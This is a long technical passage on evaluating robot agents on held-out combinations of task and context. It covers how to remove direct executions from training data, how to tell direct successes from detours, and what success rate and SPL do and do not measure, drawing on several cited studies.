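Suppose a family wants a robot to open a drawer beside a window that they keep closed but unlocked. The window's lock may be stuck. Two sellers have each run their robot 100 times on the drawer test, using a lock that worked. The figures are invented:

| Result | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the drawer directly | 25 | 75 |
| Opened it by locking and unlocking the window | 70 | 5 |
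| Failed | 5 | 20 |
| Average time of a successful run | 50 seconds | 75 seconds |

Robot A has a higher plain success rate than Robot B, 95% to 80%. It is also faster, because Robot B pulls slowly and often has to regrip the handle. But Robot B has the higher direct success rate, 75% to 25%.

Now suppose the button fails to lock the window with probability q, and that this ends the run before either robot tries the direct pull. Robot A's success rate at home is then (95 − 70q)% and Robot B's is (80 − 5q)%. The two are equal when q is about 0.23. If the button fails less often than that, Robot A still opens the drawer more reliably. If the button never works, Robot A succeeds in 25% of runs and Robot B in 75%, which are their direct success rates.

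If the lock instead engages and then jams, Robot A opens the drawer but leaves the family with a window they cannot open. If they consider this five times as bad as a drawer that stays shut, and q is now the probability of a jam, the expected harm over 100 requests, counting each shut drawer as 1, is 5 + 350q for Robot A and 20 + 25q for Robot B. Robot B becomes the better choice once q exceeds about 0.05, although a test that checked only the drawer would still give Robot A 95%.

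The family should buy Robot B if they think the lock is likely to stick, and Robot A if the lock is sound and they don't mind the robot using it. These calculations could underrate Robot A, which might pull the drawer if the button fails. The family could find out by disabling the button and counting plain successes. That count would help them more than a direct success rate from the seller's laboratory, which is more useful to someone who cannot test every home where the robot will work.

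| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Will the agent deliver the result? | Plain success rate, under the conditions of use |
| Can it do the held-out task in the held-out context? | Direct success rate, alongside the plain rate |
| Does it work efficiently? | Time, number of actions or SPL |
| Does it respect rules and leave other things alone on the way? | Violations and unrequested changes during the run |

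## Holding out combinations of task and context

A direct success is evidence of generalisation only if the agent had no direct solution to copy. An evaluator who starts from an existing dataset can arrange this in seven steps:

1. List the tasks and contexts, and count how often each pairing occurs.
2. Choose pairings whose task is common in other contexts and whose context is common with other tasks.
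3. Remove every direct execution of the chosen pairings.
4. Search the remaining data for executions that the removal missed.
5. Confirm that the direct route is physically possible from the test's starting states.
6. Record which detours the remaining data still support.
7. Train the agent again, from scratch, on the remaining data.

### Choosing the pairings

It is safer to hold out pairings that occur in the original data than pairings that it already lacks, because every recording of a pairing proves that it is possible. Some of the missing pairings are missing because they are impossible. In the drawer scene, the arm cannot open a locked drawer or put the cube into a closed one. An agent tested on the locked drawer could succeed only by unlocking it first, so its direct success rate would be zero however well it generalised.

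Kim and colleagues did this for all eight of their pairings. The puzzle's buttons have numbers from 0 to 15, row by row.

| Task | Context | Steps removed | Executions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | Drawer closed, window closed and unlocked | 5,070 | 338 |
| Close the window | Window open, drawer closed and locked | 6,960 | 464 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | Cube outside, drawer open, window open and locked | 1,110 | 74 |
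| Press button 5 (interior) | One colour pattern of 5 buttons | 1,080 | 54 |
| Press button 2 (edge) | One colour pattern of 4 buttons | 2,740 | 137 |
| Press button 15 (corner) | One colour pattern of 3 buttons | 4,680 | 234 |
| Press button 10 (interior) | One colour pattern of 5 buttons | 1,080 | 54 |
| Press button 0 (corner) | One colour pattern of 3 buttons | 4,320 | 216 |

Kim and colleagues report the steps. The last column shows these steps divided by the length of each cut, which was 15 steps in the scene and 20 in the puzzle.

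The puzzle figures allow a rough estimate of how much the agent could still learn about each button. Each context specifies the colours of the target button and all its neighbours, which makes five buttons for an interior target, four for an edge target and three for a corner target. With two colours per button, these groups have 32, 16 and 8 possible patterns. If all patterns are equally common, holding one out removes 1/32, 1/16 or 1/8 of the presses of the target button, so at least seven-eighths remain. Dividing the number of executions removed by these fractions gives between about 1,700 and 2,200 presses of each target button in the original data. These totals are similar, as expected if the scripted controllers chose buttons at random.

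The same estimate is not possible for the scene figures, because Kim and colleagues do not report how many drawer openings, window closings and cube placements remained in the dataset. The three cuts together removed 13,140 steps, or 1.3% of the dataset's one million.

### Removing the direct executions

Kim and colleagues found each moment when the arm completed the task. If the context matched, they deleted the steps leading up to that moment and treated the pieces on either side as separate episodes.

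Keeping the parts before and after the cut as separate episodes matters as much as deleting the steps between them. Joining the parts would create a single false step in which a closed drawer becomes open beside a closed, unlocked window. Value learning would treat that step as a good shortcut. Separate episodes also stop hindsight relabelling from pairing a state before the cut with a goal after it.

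They do not say at which step the context had to match. This matters for the drawer because the context includes "drawer closed", which is no longer true once the arm has opened it. If the rule checked the context 15 steps before completion, and one slow opening took 25 steps, the drawer would already be ajar at the check. The context would not match, and the whole opening would stay in the data. An earlier check would catch this opening, but a cut of 15 steps would leave the first 10, which could show the arm gripping the handle and starting to pull in the held-out context.

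Kim and colleagues also don't say whether they removed all the pairings for a scene from one dataset or made a separate dataset for each pairing. If they used one dataset, an agent tested on the drawer would also lack the window and cube pairings, so it would have slightly less to learn from. They don't describe a search for missed executions or explain how they chose the starting and goal states for the test.

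### Checking what remains

A search for executions that the removal missed should use a broader rule than the removal did, or it will miss the same ones. For the drawer, the evaluator can list every step in which the drawer moves outwards while the window is closed and unlocked, whether or not the drawer ends up open. A movement of a few millimetres may be a bump from the arm, but a long one is part of an opening.

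Contexts also have fuzzy boundaries. A rule may class a window that is a centimetre ajar as open, but a neural network may process that scene almost exactly like one with a closed window. An opening recorded in that scene is then nearly an example of the held-out pairing. The evaluator can also remove openings within a margin around the context, or at least report how many there are.

Training can also reintroduce direct executions after the evaluator has removed them from the data. The data still include trajectories in which the arm closes the drawer while the window is closed and unlocked, and a training procedure that plays trajectories backwards would turn each closing into an opening. Ghugare and colleagues used relabelling with goals from other trajectories to improve stitching, but this can pair the test's start with its goal again. A network trained earlier on the complete data may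 also retain information from the executions the evaluator removed. The method of Kim and colleagues learns to represent changes before it learns its policies, so the component that represents changes needs retraining on the reduced data too. Kim and colleagues do not say in their description of the test whether they did this.

For the physical check, the removed recordings show that the arm can open the drawer in the held-out context, but not that it can do so from every starting state in the test. For example, the cube might be in front of the drawer. A scripted controller or a human operator can find out by trying the direct route from each starting state.

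The detours are easier to list if the scene is described by five yes-or-no conditions: whether the drawer is open, the drawer is locked, the window is open, the window is locked, and the cube is in the drawer. Each manipulation changes one condition. The start and goal of the drawer test differ only in whether the drawer is open, so the shortest routes that avoid opening it directly take three manipulations. The agent changes one other condition, opens the drawer, and then restores the condition it changed.

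Only changing the window's lock or the window's position can make opening the drawer a familiar pairing, and these changes give the two detours that Kim and colleagues describe. Locking the drawer would prevent the opening, and moving the cube would leave the window closed and unlocked, so the pairing would still be unseen. The window pairing has one detour of this length (unlock the drawer, close the window, lock the drawer), and so does the cube pairing (unlock the window, put the cube in, lock the window). The puzzle has more detours, because ten other buttons change at least one of the colours in the context of button 5, and the agent could press any of them before and after the target.

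The conditions have to include everything that affects whether a step will work. Jacobson and Xue (2026), in *Zero-shot Imitation Learning by Latent Topology Mapping*, built a graph of demonstrated behaviour in a maze with locked doors. Their learned planner takes account of the places already visited. When they replaced it with a plain search of the graph, the search returned impossible routes, such as one that opened the blue lock with the red key. An evaluator who lists detours by joining segments can likewise count routes that no agent could follow.

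The last step is to retrain the agent, and it is worth training a second agent as a control. Removing the drawer pairing also makes 338 cuts in the data, which shorten the episodes and take away some practice at moving the arm. Training the second agent on data with the same number of cuts in random places would show how much of any drop in performance comes from the cutting. Kim and colleagues do not report this comparison.

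### Keeping or removing complete detours

The most important choice is what to do with trajectories that already contain a whole detour. Consider a dataset of six trajectories, in all of which the window stays closed:

| Trajectory | What the arm does | Remove direct executions | Remove complete detours too |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opens the drawer while the window is unlocked | Delete | Delete |
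| B | Locks the window, opens the drawer, unlocks the window | Keep | Split or delete |
| C | Locks the window while the drawer is closed | Keep | Keep |
| D | Opens the drawer while the window is locked | Keep | Keep |
| E | Unlocks the window while the drawer is open | Keep | Keep |
| F | Closes the drawer while the window is unlocked | Keep | Keep |

Deleting A is enough to make the pairing unseen. The arm still opens the drawer in B and D, and the unlocked window appears with other tasks in C and F. But B runs from the test's starting state to the test's goal, so hindsight relabelling still turns it into a worked example of the test.

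In the stricter version, the evaluator also deletes B or, to keep its steps in the data, splits it into two episodes just after the arm locks the window. No remaining episode then leads from the start to the goal. F contains both states, but the goal comes before the start, and relabelling uses only later states as goals. The agent can still take the detour, but it now has to stitch the three parts together from C, D and E.

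In real data, the start and goal states may be many steps apart. Episodes in the drawer dataset average a thousand steps, so the arm could begin with the drawer closed, do a dozen unrelated things, and reach the goal several hundred steps later. A search for complete detours has to look for episodes where the goal state follows the starting state, however many steps later, with some tolerance for the cube's exact position.

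Direct success means the same thing in both versions, but in the stricter version a detour shows that the agent can at least stitch. The direct success rate may also rise in that version, because the agent no longer learns from B to begin by moving towards the window's button. An evaluator can train one agent on each version and compare their detour successes to see how far the agent relied on complete examples.

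Kim and colleagues used the more lenient version, since their rule keeps openings beside a locked or open window. They do not report how many complete detours stayed in the data. Some of the detour successes they observed could therefore be close copies of training episodes.

An evaluator can also remove every detour. The arm can reach a scene with an open drawer and a closed, unlocked window only by opening the drawer last, unlocking the window last, or closing the window last. If the evaluator removes every example of all three, no detour of any length remains in the data. A separate direct success rate would then matter much less, because any other route would also need an unseen step. But the agent would train without three pairings instead of one, and with less data on scenes with an open drawer, so a failure would be harder to attribute to the pairing under test.

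### Preventing detours by design

Other researchers have held out combinations in settings where the agent has less opportunity to change the context. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) used mazes that each contain 20 objects. During training, 15 of the objects in each maze served as targets, and the 5 left out differed from maze to maze. An agent learned to find a given object in some mazes and then had to find it in another maze where it had never been a target. In one version, the agent saw 3,072 mazes of 49 rooms as images and learned by trial and error. In the other, it received 100 mazes of 25 rooms as text and learned by copying the best routes.

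Here the maze is the context and the target is the task. As in the mazes of Hu and colleagues, the agent cannot change the context, so it cannot take a detour like the one with the drawer. It can still find an object by wandering, and Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that this is enough for some success. They also tested the 15 trained targets from new starting places, which helps to distinguish difficulty with a new target from difficulty with a new start.

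This design would not suit an agent that uses hindsight relabelling. The agents often passed the withheld objects during training, and relabelling would turn each pass into an example of reaching that object. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem because they trained their agents only on the assigned targets. For the agents in the drawer test, an evaluator would also have to remove the passes.

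Miconi, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks*, withheld a combination of several elements in a grid world. Zombies chase the agent and reduce its score. "Angels" kill zombies on contact. A single-use "killer block" can destroy one zombie or dig through one door. In the test, the agent stands among zombies with one killer block nearby. The angels are shut in one room, and a second room holds only a cow, as a distraction. The best solution is to dig through the angels' door and let them out.

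Training levels could contain any of these four elements (zombies, angels, killer blocks and diggable doors) but never all of them. For the agent itself, Miconi and colleagues used a stricter rule that excluded any level that combined zombies, angels and killer blocks, with or without a door. That leaves 14 of the 16 possible selections from the four elements. Because they generated the levels themselves, they could block the combination before training, and checking for leakage only requires inspecting the starting layouts.

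The agent can still choose a familiar alternative in the test by using the block on a zombie, as it might have done in training, and collecting a smaller reward. Unlike a detour to the same result, this choice partly shows in the score, because killing all four zombies is worth 8 points and killing one is worth 2, before any losses. The total alone still would not identify the route, and Miconi and colleagues also counted how often the agent opened the angels' door.

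They also point out that a new combination can be easy if the agent can deal with each element separately, so they wanted a task whose elements have to interact. Kim and colleagues wanted nearly the opposite, a context that makes no difference to the task, so that a known action would still work. Their test measures whether an agent recognises that an unfamiliar setting is irrelevant, while the earlier one measures whether it can plan with a new set of parts.

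### Designs that allow familiar routes

In Jacobson and Xue's maze, each of four diamonds lies behind a locked door, and each door needs a particular pair of keys. Each goal is to deliver two of the diamonds to a barrel in a given order, so there are 12 possible goals. With three starting arrangements, there are 36 pairs of start and goal. Jacobson and Xue demonstrated six goals from each start and withheld the other six, so 18 pairs were unseen.

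Jacobson and Xue also included 120 failed demonstrations, such as attempts to open a door with the wrong key. These could have leaked useful behaviour, because an attempt that fails at the last door may still show most of the route. To prevent this, they took the failures only from the 18 demonstrated pairs and made sure that none contained a successful beginning of a withheld pair.

Each withheld pair combines a start with a goal, as in the mazes of Ghugare and colleagues, so the intended solution is a route made of familiar segments. Jacobson and Xue's method can only succeed this way, because it gives zero probability to any link between places that does not appear in the demonstrations. It solved 55% of the unseen pairs and 72.2% of the demonstrated ones. These figures show that it can stitch familiar segments together, and a direct success rate would add no information.

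*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) holds out combinations of states and actions. It tests world models, which predict how an action will change a scene and which a planner can use to choose actions. In one of the four base tasks, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. When the agent is far from the block, the recordings nearly always show it moving towards the block. In a variant, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block, which requires familiar movements in places where the recordings rarely include them.

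Such gaps can hide a serious fault. If the recordings always pair a state z with the expert's action π(z), a model could ignore the action it receives and always predict the result of π(z). It would make no errors on the training data but would be useless for planning. Only a test with other actions in the same states can reveal this fault.

The benchmark has eight variants with 400 episodes each. To confirm that every part is familiar, Nam and colleagues compare each factor, such as the block's position or the agent's movement, with the base data in three ways:

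- At least 99% of the test values must lie between the lowest and highest values in the base data.
- At least 95% must be no further from the average, allowing for the spread of the data, than the nearest 99% of base values.
- At least 95% must lie where the base data are reasonably dense, meaning above the density that 99% of base values exceed.

They drop the range check for angles, which have no natural lowest value. All the variants passed. As a further check, they join the action and all parts of the state into one list of 4 to 33 numbers and estimate what share of these lists falls in a dense region of the base data. A low share means the combination is rare.

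The checks show only that the test combinations are rare in the base data, so some may occur there and would not count as unseen by the definition used for the drawer test. But the checks suit continuous quantities, for which an evaluator would otherwise have to invent categories such as "near the block".

Whether the agent can take a detour depends on the measure. When the planner has to reach a goal, it may find a route through well-covered combinations, and Nam and colleagues note that its exact path does not matter for success. In the variants without contact, models that received the true state instead of images planned about as well as on the base task or better. They did worse in all the variants that required handling an object, where contact leaves fewer workable routes. When the model instead has to predict the result of a recorded sequence of actions, it cannot take a detour because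 it cannot choose an easier sequence.

### Signs of a faulty split

Leaked examples tend to inflate the direct success rate, but an agent that generalises well would also have a high rate. A better sign of a leak is a sharp drop in the rate when the evaluator lengthens each cut, say from 15 steps to 30, or widens the margin around the context. If the agent was generalising from other contexts, removing a few more steps from this one should make little difference.

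If a part is too rare, the agent will also do badly on trained pairings that contain it. The strongest rival method that Jacobson and Xue tested solved one of the 18 unseen pairs and only two of the 18 demonstrated pairs. It had barely learned the maze, so its score on unseen pairs doesn't show a specific failure to combine. The cube pairing in the drawer scene may have a milder form of this problem. It had the fewest executions to remove, and GCIQL with a learned goal representation reached the goal there in 25% of runs, against more than 80% for the other two scene pairings. Placing a cube is also harder than moving a drawer, so telling scarcity from difficulty would require testing cube placement in trained contexts.

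If a pairing is impossible, every agent will have a direct success rate of zero, even one trained on the complete data, while detours continue to succeed. The scripted controller will also fail. If a pairing is impossible only from some starts, the failures will cluster around particular positions of the cube or the arm. The evaluator should remove those starts before comparing agents, because they lower every agent's direct success rate and can make a capable agent seem to prefer the detour.

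## Deciding whether a successful run was direct

After the test, the evaluator must decide from the recorded runs which successes were direct. A clean pull of the drawer is easy to tell from a complete lock-open-unlock detour. A run is harder to label if the arm pulls at the drawer, loses its grip and then takes the detour.

### What Kim and colleagues report

Kim and colleagues do not give the rule they used to decide whether a successful run was direct, either in the paper or on their project page. They write in the main text that the direct success rate "counts only trajectories that solve the intended held-out task directly". In Appendix F.3, they write that the test "checks whether the agent solves the given single task directly" rather than detouring through familiar pairings. They do not specify which events disqualify a run, how many steps a direct run may take, or whether a person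 or a program assigned the labels.

They excluded detours because a detour takes longer than the pull. That reason is consistent with a limit on the number of steps, but equally with a check on the window. Given the size of the test, a program is more likely than a person to have judged the attempts. They tested five methods on eight pairings, with four training runs per method and three evaluations per training run. If they made the benchmark's usual 50 attempts at each evaluation, that comes to 24,000 attempts.

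Without the rule for counting a run as direct, another laboratory could label the same recordings differently. In the drawer test, 41% of the full method's runs reached the goal but did not count as direct. Kim and colleagues interpret these runs as detours, but some could be slow pulls if the rule sets a step limit, or pulls in which the arm bumped the window if the rule checks the window strictly.

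This uncertainty matters most when two methods have similar direct rates. The full method's rate was four percentage points higher than GCIQL's with a learned goal representation, so a rule that misjudged 5% of one method's runs could reverse their order. The agent with analogies but no bilinear structure was 28 points below the full method, a gap too large for a few misjudged runs to explain.

In the puzzle, five of the other buttons (3, 11, 12, 14 and 15) have no effect on the colours in the context of button 5. An agent could press button 12, then button 5, then button 12 again. It would press button 5 in exactly the held-out pattern, but it would not have solved only "the given single task". Kim and colleagues do not say how they would label this run.

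### Checking for changes to the context

The event rule follows most closely from the definition of direct success. A successful run is direct if no context variable changes before the agent has done the task. For the drawer, the variables are the window's position and its lock:

```
if the run did not reach the goal:
    return "failure"
done = the step at which the drawer last became open
for each step from the start to done:
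    if the window is open or locked:
        return "not direct"
return "direct"
```

The drawer's position is not among the variables, because it has to change for the task and checking it would disqualify every run.

The rule uses the last opening because the drawer may open more than once. Suppose the arm pulls the drawer open but knocks the cube out of place, so it has not reached the goal. If it then closes the drawer, locks the window and opens the drawer again, the opening that leads to the goal is the familiar one.

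The label is "not direct" rather than "detour" because a run with this label may contain unfamiliar steps. For example, an arm might lock the window and then lever the drawer open with the cube, a step that appears in no training trajectory.

"Open" and "closed" should mean the same when judging a run as they did when the evaluator removed the direct executions from the training data. If the evaluator classed a window as open once it was 10 millimetres ajar, the training data can still include drawer openings beside a window 12 millimetres ajar. An arm that pushes the window 12 millimetres before pulling the drawer has therefore moved to a familiar pairing. A push of only 5 millimetres leaves the window closed under that definition, so the combination is still unseen.

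A program can apply the event rule to every run, and anyone with the recordings can check the result. Speed doesn't affect the result, so a clumsy agent still gets full credit for a direct pull. The rule's main weakness is that someone has to list the context variables, and if the list omits the lock, a lock-open-unlock detour counts as direct.

The rule can also be too strict. An arm might lock the window, unlock it again and then pull the drawer. It did the held-out task in the held-out context, but the run fails the rule because the context changed earlier. An evaluator who wants to count such a run as direct can start the check when the drawer begins to move. The stricter version gives a lower direct success rate and is easier to defend, because an agent that operates the lock first may be following part of a familiar sequence.

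Either version needs a complete record. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a navigation benchmark set in Minecraft, estimates distances from positions sampled about once a second and notes that this may miss movement between samples. Sampling at that rate would probably still show that a window stayed locked while the arm opened the drawer, but it might miss a brief push. In a simulator, the evaluator can avoid the problem by saving the state at every step.

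### Setting a limit on length

A simpler rule counts a success as direct if it took no more than a set number of steps. It requires only a step count, so it works on a real robot that has no sensor on the window's lock.

The brain-imaging study *Does an Oblique/Slanted Perspective during Virtual Navigation Engage Both Egocentric and Allocentric* applied a similar rule to people. Participants watched a film of a route, then tried to find a shortcut with a joystick. A trial counted as correct if the participant did not abandon it and took a path shorter than the one in the film.

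The results of such a test can depend heavily on the limit. In *Tracing a Route and Finding a Shortcut*, 116 people learned a route through a virtual environment and then looked for a shorter one. Fifty found one of the two shortest routes, and 23 took a route slightly longer than those. Another 11 took a route only slightly shorter than the one they had learned, 13 repeated the learned route, and 18 went much further. The success rate is 43% if only the shortest routes count, but 72% if any route shorter than the learned one counts, assuming that includes the 23 slightly longer routes.

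For the drawer, a step limit works only if the slowest direct run takes fewer steps than the fastest detour. Suppose the pull takes 20 steps and pressing a button takes 10, so the detour takes 40. A limit of 30 accepts the 20-step pull and rejects the detour, but it also rejects a direct pull that takes 35. Raising the limit to 45 accepts that slower pull, but also the detour.

A step limit also makes the label depend on how efficiently the agent performs the familiar steps. If further training cut the detour from 40 steps to 28, bringing it under the limit, the label would change from "not direct" to "direct" even though the route was the same. The evaluator also has to adjust the limit for the starting position, because an arm that begins far from the handle needs more steps for the same pull.

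### Comparing runs with the training data

The evaluator can also look for each step of a run in the training data. The agent took a familiar route if every step has a close match, and did something new if the steps that open the drawer have none. This comparison doesn't require a list of context variables, so it could detect a detour that nobody foresaw.

The evaluator has to compare pairs of successive states, rather than individual object positions, to tell whether the drawer is opening or closing. Every position the drawer passes through in a direct pull also occurs, in reverse order, in the remaining recordings of the arm closing it beside the same window.

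Comparing whole routes would cause a different error. *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, a study of how people learn a maze, compared the routes participants took in a test with those they had walked while exploring. The route was new in 62.6% of successful "direct" trials and 90.1% of successful "detour" trials. This was good evidence that participants had learned more than fixed routes. But a route can be new as a whole even if the person has walked every part of it. A drawer detour assembled from parts of three training episodes would also count as new, although each of its steps is familiar.

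The evaluator also has to decide how close a match must be. One way is to set aside some ordinary training episodes and choose a distance that 99% of their steps fall within. About 1% of familiar steps would then appear new. If these errors were independent, a 40-step detour would have about a 33% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Requiring several unmatched steps in a row or ignoring small differences in the arm's posture would reduce these false alarms.

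This method is therefore more useful as a check on the event rule than as a replacement for it. If a run is "not direct" and all its steps have close matches, the evaluator can call it a detour with more confidence.

### Asking people to label the runs

A person watching a video can recognise an unusual route and often tell an accidental bump from a deliberate push. On a real robot, video may be the only record of what happened to the window. But a viewer may miss a change in the lock or judge a favoured method more generously. The evaluator can reduce this bias by hiding which agent produced each video.

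Labelling 24,000 runs by hand would also be slow, taking one person about 133 hours at 20 seconds per run. Labelling a random sample by hand would be enough to check the labels from a program.

At least two people should label the same runs independently. Qian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IntentionNav*, did this for a different kind of judgement. Their benchmark gives a robot indirect requests such as "I need something to warm this food", and two sets of labels recorded which of four kinds of clue each request contained. On 100 requests, the labels agreed 91% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

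κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The same raw agreement could be much weaker evidence of reliable labels for drawer runs. Suppose two people each label 90% of the successful runs as direct. They would agree on 82% of runs by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an agreement of 91% would give a kappa of only 0.5. Evaluators should therefore report kappa as well as raw agreement, and check how often the two people agreed on the rarer label.

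### Five runs of the drawer test

Five invented runs show where the methods differ. All of them reach the goal.

- In the clean pull, the arm opens the drawer in 20 steps.
- In the detour, the arm locks the window in 10 steps, opens the drawer in 20 and unlocks the window in 10.
- In the slow pull, the arm loses its grip twice and needs 40 steps, but never touches the window.
- In the run with a bump, the arm's elbow pushes the window 5 millimetres ajar during the pull. The run takes 22 steps, and the success test tolerates the small gap.
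- In the run with a failed pull, the arm moves the drawer 30 millimetres in 15 steps and loses its grip. The drawer slides shut, and the arm then takes the 40-step detour.

The event rule in the table treats a window as closed if it is less than 10 millimetres ajar, and the step limit is 30. The comparison with training data counts a run as direct if it contains several consecutive steps that move the drawer and have no close match in that data.

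| Run | Steps | Event rule | Step limit | Training data | Human viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pull | 20 | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Detour | 40 | Not direct | Not direct | Not direct | Not direct |
| Slow pull | 40 | Direct | Not direct | Direct | Direct |
| Pull with a bump | 22 | Direct | Direct | Depends on the distance allowed | Probably direct |
| Failed pull, then detour | 55 | Not direct | Not direct | Direct | Could be either |

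The step limit gives the wrong answer for the slow pull, which is direct however long it takes.

The bump is a problem for any method that depends on a tolerance. The run would fail an event rule that allowed no window movement. In the comparison with training data, the nearest remaining openings have a window at least 10 millimetres ajar, only 5 millimetres more than in this run. If the evaluator accepts matches that close, the pull looks familiar.

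In the last run, comparison with the training data shows that the failed pull was new, but the agent reached the goal by the familiar route, so by definition the run was not a direct success. The failed pull still shows that the agent does not always avoid the direct route and may simply be bad at it. An evaluator can count such attempts separately, without adding them to the direct success rate.

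The event rule with a stated tolerance is the best default for simulated tests. It gives each of the five runs a defensible label and requires the evaluator to state what counts as context.

### Settling borderline cases before the test

Suppose that in 100 runs each, agent X has 50 clean pulls and 10 pulls with a bump, while agent Y has 55 clean pulls and none with a bump. X leads 60% to 55% if pulls with a bump count as direct, and Y leads 55% to 50% if they don't. An evaluator who decides how to count bumps after seeing these results is therefore also deciding which agent wins, perhaps without noticing.

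In *IntentionNav*, the choice of rule affects the result far more. The robot succeeded in 24.9% of runs when it had to finish within two metres of the target. Qian and colleagues calculate that the figure would rise to 68.7% if a run counted as a success as soon as the robot came that close. Success also rose from 12.0% with a one-metre limit to 34.6% with a three-metre limit. They report these figures separately, so readers can see how often the robot reached the right area but did not finish there.

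For the drawer test, the evaluator should write down these decisions before running the trained agent:

- which variables belong to the context, and how far each may move before it counts as changed;
- whether the check begins at the start of the run or when the drawer first moves;
- how to label a bump that the agent corrects, and a failed pull followed by a detour;
- how often the recording saves the state.

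The evaluator can test the rule on runs from a scripted controller, which can produce clean pulls, slow pulls, bumps and both kinds of detour. The rule should give each run the intended label. The evaluator should make any changes to the rule at this stage. If an unforeseen kind of run appears later, the evaluator can report the direct success rate both with and without those runs.

### What SPL measures

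Many navigation papers report success weighted by path length, or SPL, alongside the success rate. For N runs,

SPL = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ),

where Sᵢ is 1 if run i succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path, and pᵢ is the length of the path that the agent took. A failed run scores 0, and a successful run along the shortest path scores 1. For a robot arm, the evaluator can use steps as the measure of length.

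No cut-off on SPL can accept the slow pull and reject the detour, because both score 0.5. Each takes 40 steps, and the shortest path takes 20. The clean pull scores 1, the pull with a bump 0.91, and the failed pull followed by the detour 0.36.

Averaging SPL over runs adds a second ambiguity. In an example that *SmallPlan* (2025) repeats, an agent that takes the shortest path in half its runs and fails in the rest has an SPL of 0.5, as does one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. An SPL of 0.5 on the drawer test could come from an agent that pulls cleanly half the time, one that always pulls slowly, or one that always takes the detour. Reporting the success rate as well distinguishes the first agent from the other two, but doesn't show which of those two it was.

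Measuring a run's length in a different unit helps only in some cases. *ADAPT* (2026), which tests robot navigation in dark industrial buildings, adds a score based on the number of actions, because some actions add little or no distance. Conversely, measuring how far the gripper travels would distinguish a detour from a pull that was slow because the arm paused, but might not distinguish it from a pull in which the arm repeatedly let go and reached for the handle again.

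The reference length ℓ also needs care. *StopWatch* (2026) points out that the usual shortest path assumes the agent already knows where the goal is, which is unfair when it has to search, so the paper adds a second score whose reference is an expert explorer's path. The drawer agent avoids this problem because it receives a full description of the goal. But an evaluator who calculated the shortest route by joining steps from the training data would miss the direct pull. The reference would then be the 40-step detour, and both the detour and the direct pull would score 1.

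### Success and SPL in the Habitat comparison

SPL can still show differences that the success rate does not. Song (2025), in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, compared two ways of training an agent in Habitat, a simulator of indoor scenes. The agent received camera images and the direction and distance to its goal. It could stop, turn 10 degrees or move forward 25 centimetres, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal.

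Song trained two agents in four scenes, with 2,000 pairs of start and goal in each. One agent learned by trial and error with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. The other learned by behaviour cloning, or imitating recorded examples, in this case shortest paths from a planner. The tests used some of the training pairs, 200 new pairs from each training scene, and 994 pairs from 14 new scenes.

On the trained pairs, the imitator scored about 96% on both success and SPL, and its SPL was 13% higher than PPO's. On new pairs, PPO did better on both measures, with a success rate of 96.75% in the training scenes. It also led on both measures in the new scenes. Its lead was larger in success than in SPL.

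Song then gave the imitator shortest paths for another 2,000 pairs per scene. On new pairs and in new scenes, the imitator nearly matched PPO's SPL but still had a clearly lower success rate. Its SPL equaled its success rate, so it took the shortest path whenever it reached the goal. PPO's SPL was below its success rate, so some of its successful paths were longer than necessary. The two agents therefore had similar SPL scores even though PPO reached the goal more often and sometimes took a longer route.

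Song suggests that PPO recombines pieces of earlier paths, including failed ones, while the imitator reproduces features of the shortest paths it has seen. The scores fit this explanation but do not establish it. A path can be longer than necessary because the agent joined familiar segments, took a wrong turn or wandered near the goal, and Song did not classify the paths.

Song attributes the recombination to temporal-difference learning, but the paper's objective compares PPO's value estimates with the full reward observed in the rest of an episode, which is closer to Monte Carlo learning. Some Monte Carlo methods could also stitch in the grid-world experiments of Bortkiewicz and colleagues, which is another reason to doubt Song's explanation. PPO also learned from its own varied attempts, while the imitator saw only shortest paths, so the difference in data could explain part of the result.

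### Locating the extra distance

*SuperNav* (2026) also examines where the extra distance comes from. In this navigation system, a language model uses camera images to choose a point to move to, and a separate controller moves the agent there. One version of the controller plans with a map of the simulated building, while another has learned to move using only images.

On 1,000 searches for household objects, the two versions had almost the same success rate at a threshold of 0.2 metres, 80.3% with the map and 79.0% without. Their SPL scores were 0.334 and 0.129. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average SPL of a successful run, which was about 0.42 with the map and 0.16 without.

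To explain the difference, *SuperNav* compares the two versions on the 693 searches in which both succeeded, so that neither looks better because its successes were easier.

| Measure | Map-based controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance travelled | 22.25 m | 50.67 m |
| Distance travelled divided by the shortest distance, within segments | 1.01 | 1.44 |
| Searches in which the robot left the target area and came back | 18.8% | 39.7% |
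| Average distance after first reaching the target area | 7.06 m | 26.75 m |

The second row measures local detours by comparing the distance travelled in each segment of a path with the shortest distance between the segment's ends. The map-based controller went almost straight between these points, while the learned one travelled 44% further than necessary.

The last row accounts for most of the difference in total distance. The learned controller travelled 28.42 metres more on average, and 19.69 metres of that (69%) came after the robot had first reached the target area. Much of the loss in SPL therefore came from moving on after arrival, which SPL alone does not distinguish from taking a roundabout route to the object.

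*SuperNav* counts a return only if the robot enters the 0.2-metre target area, moves at least a metre away and enters again. The gap between the two distances prevents small movements at the edge of the area from counting as repeated visits. An evaluator can treat the window the same way, counting it as opened at 10 millimetres and as closed again only below 5, so that small movements around the 10-millimetre mark count as one opening instead of several.

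Even a well-defined event does not show why the agent caused it. *SuperNav* notes that some returns are legitimate, because the robot may be checking that it found the right object or recovering from a failed movement. Turning on the spot can also be useful, since it gives the robot new views without adding distance. The paper still concludes that the learned controller was inefficient, because it had longer local detours, more returns and more travel after arrival. The paper does not count how many returns were legitimate, so the 39.7% does not measure wasted visits.

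## Calculating and comparing the success rates

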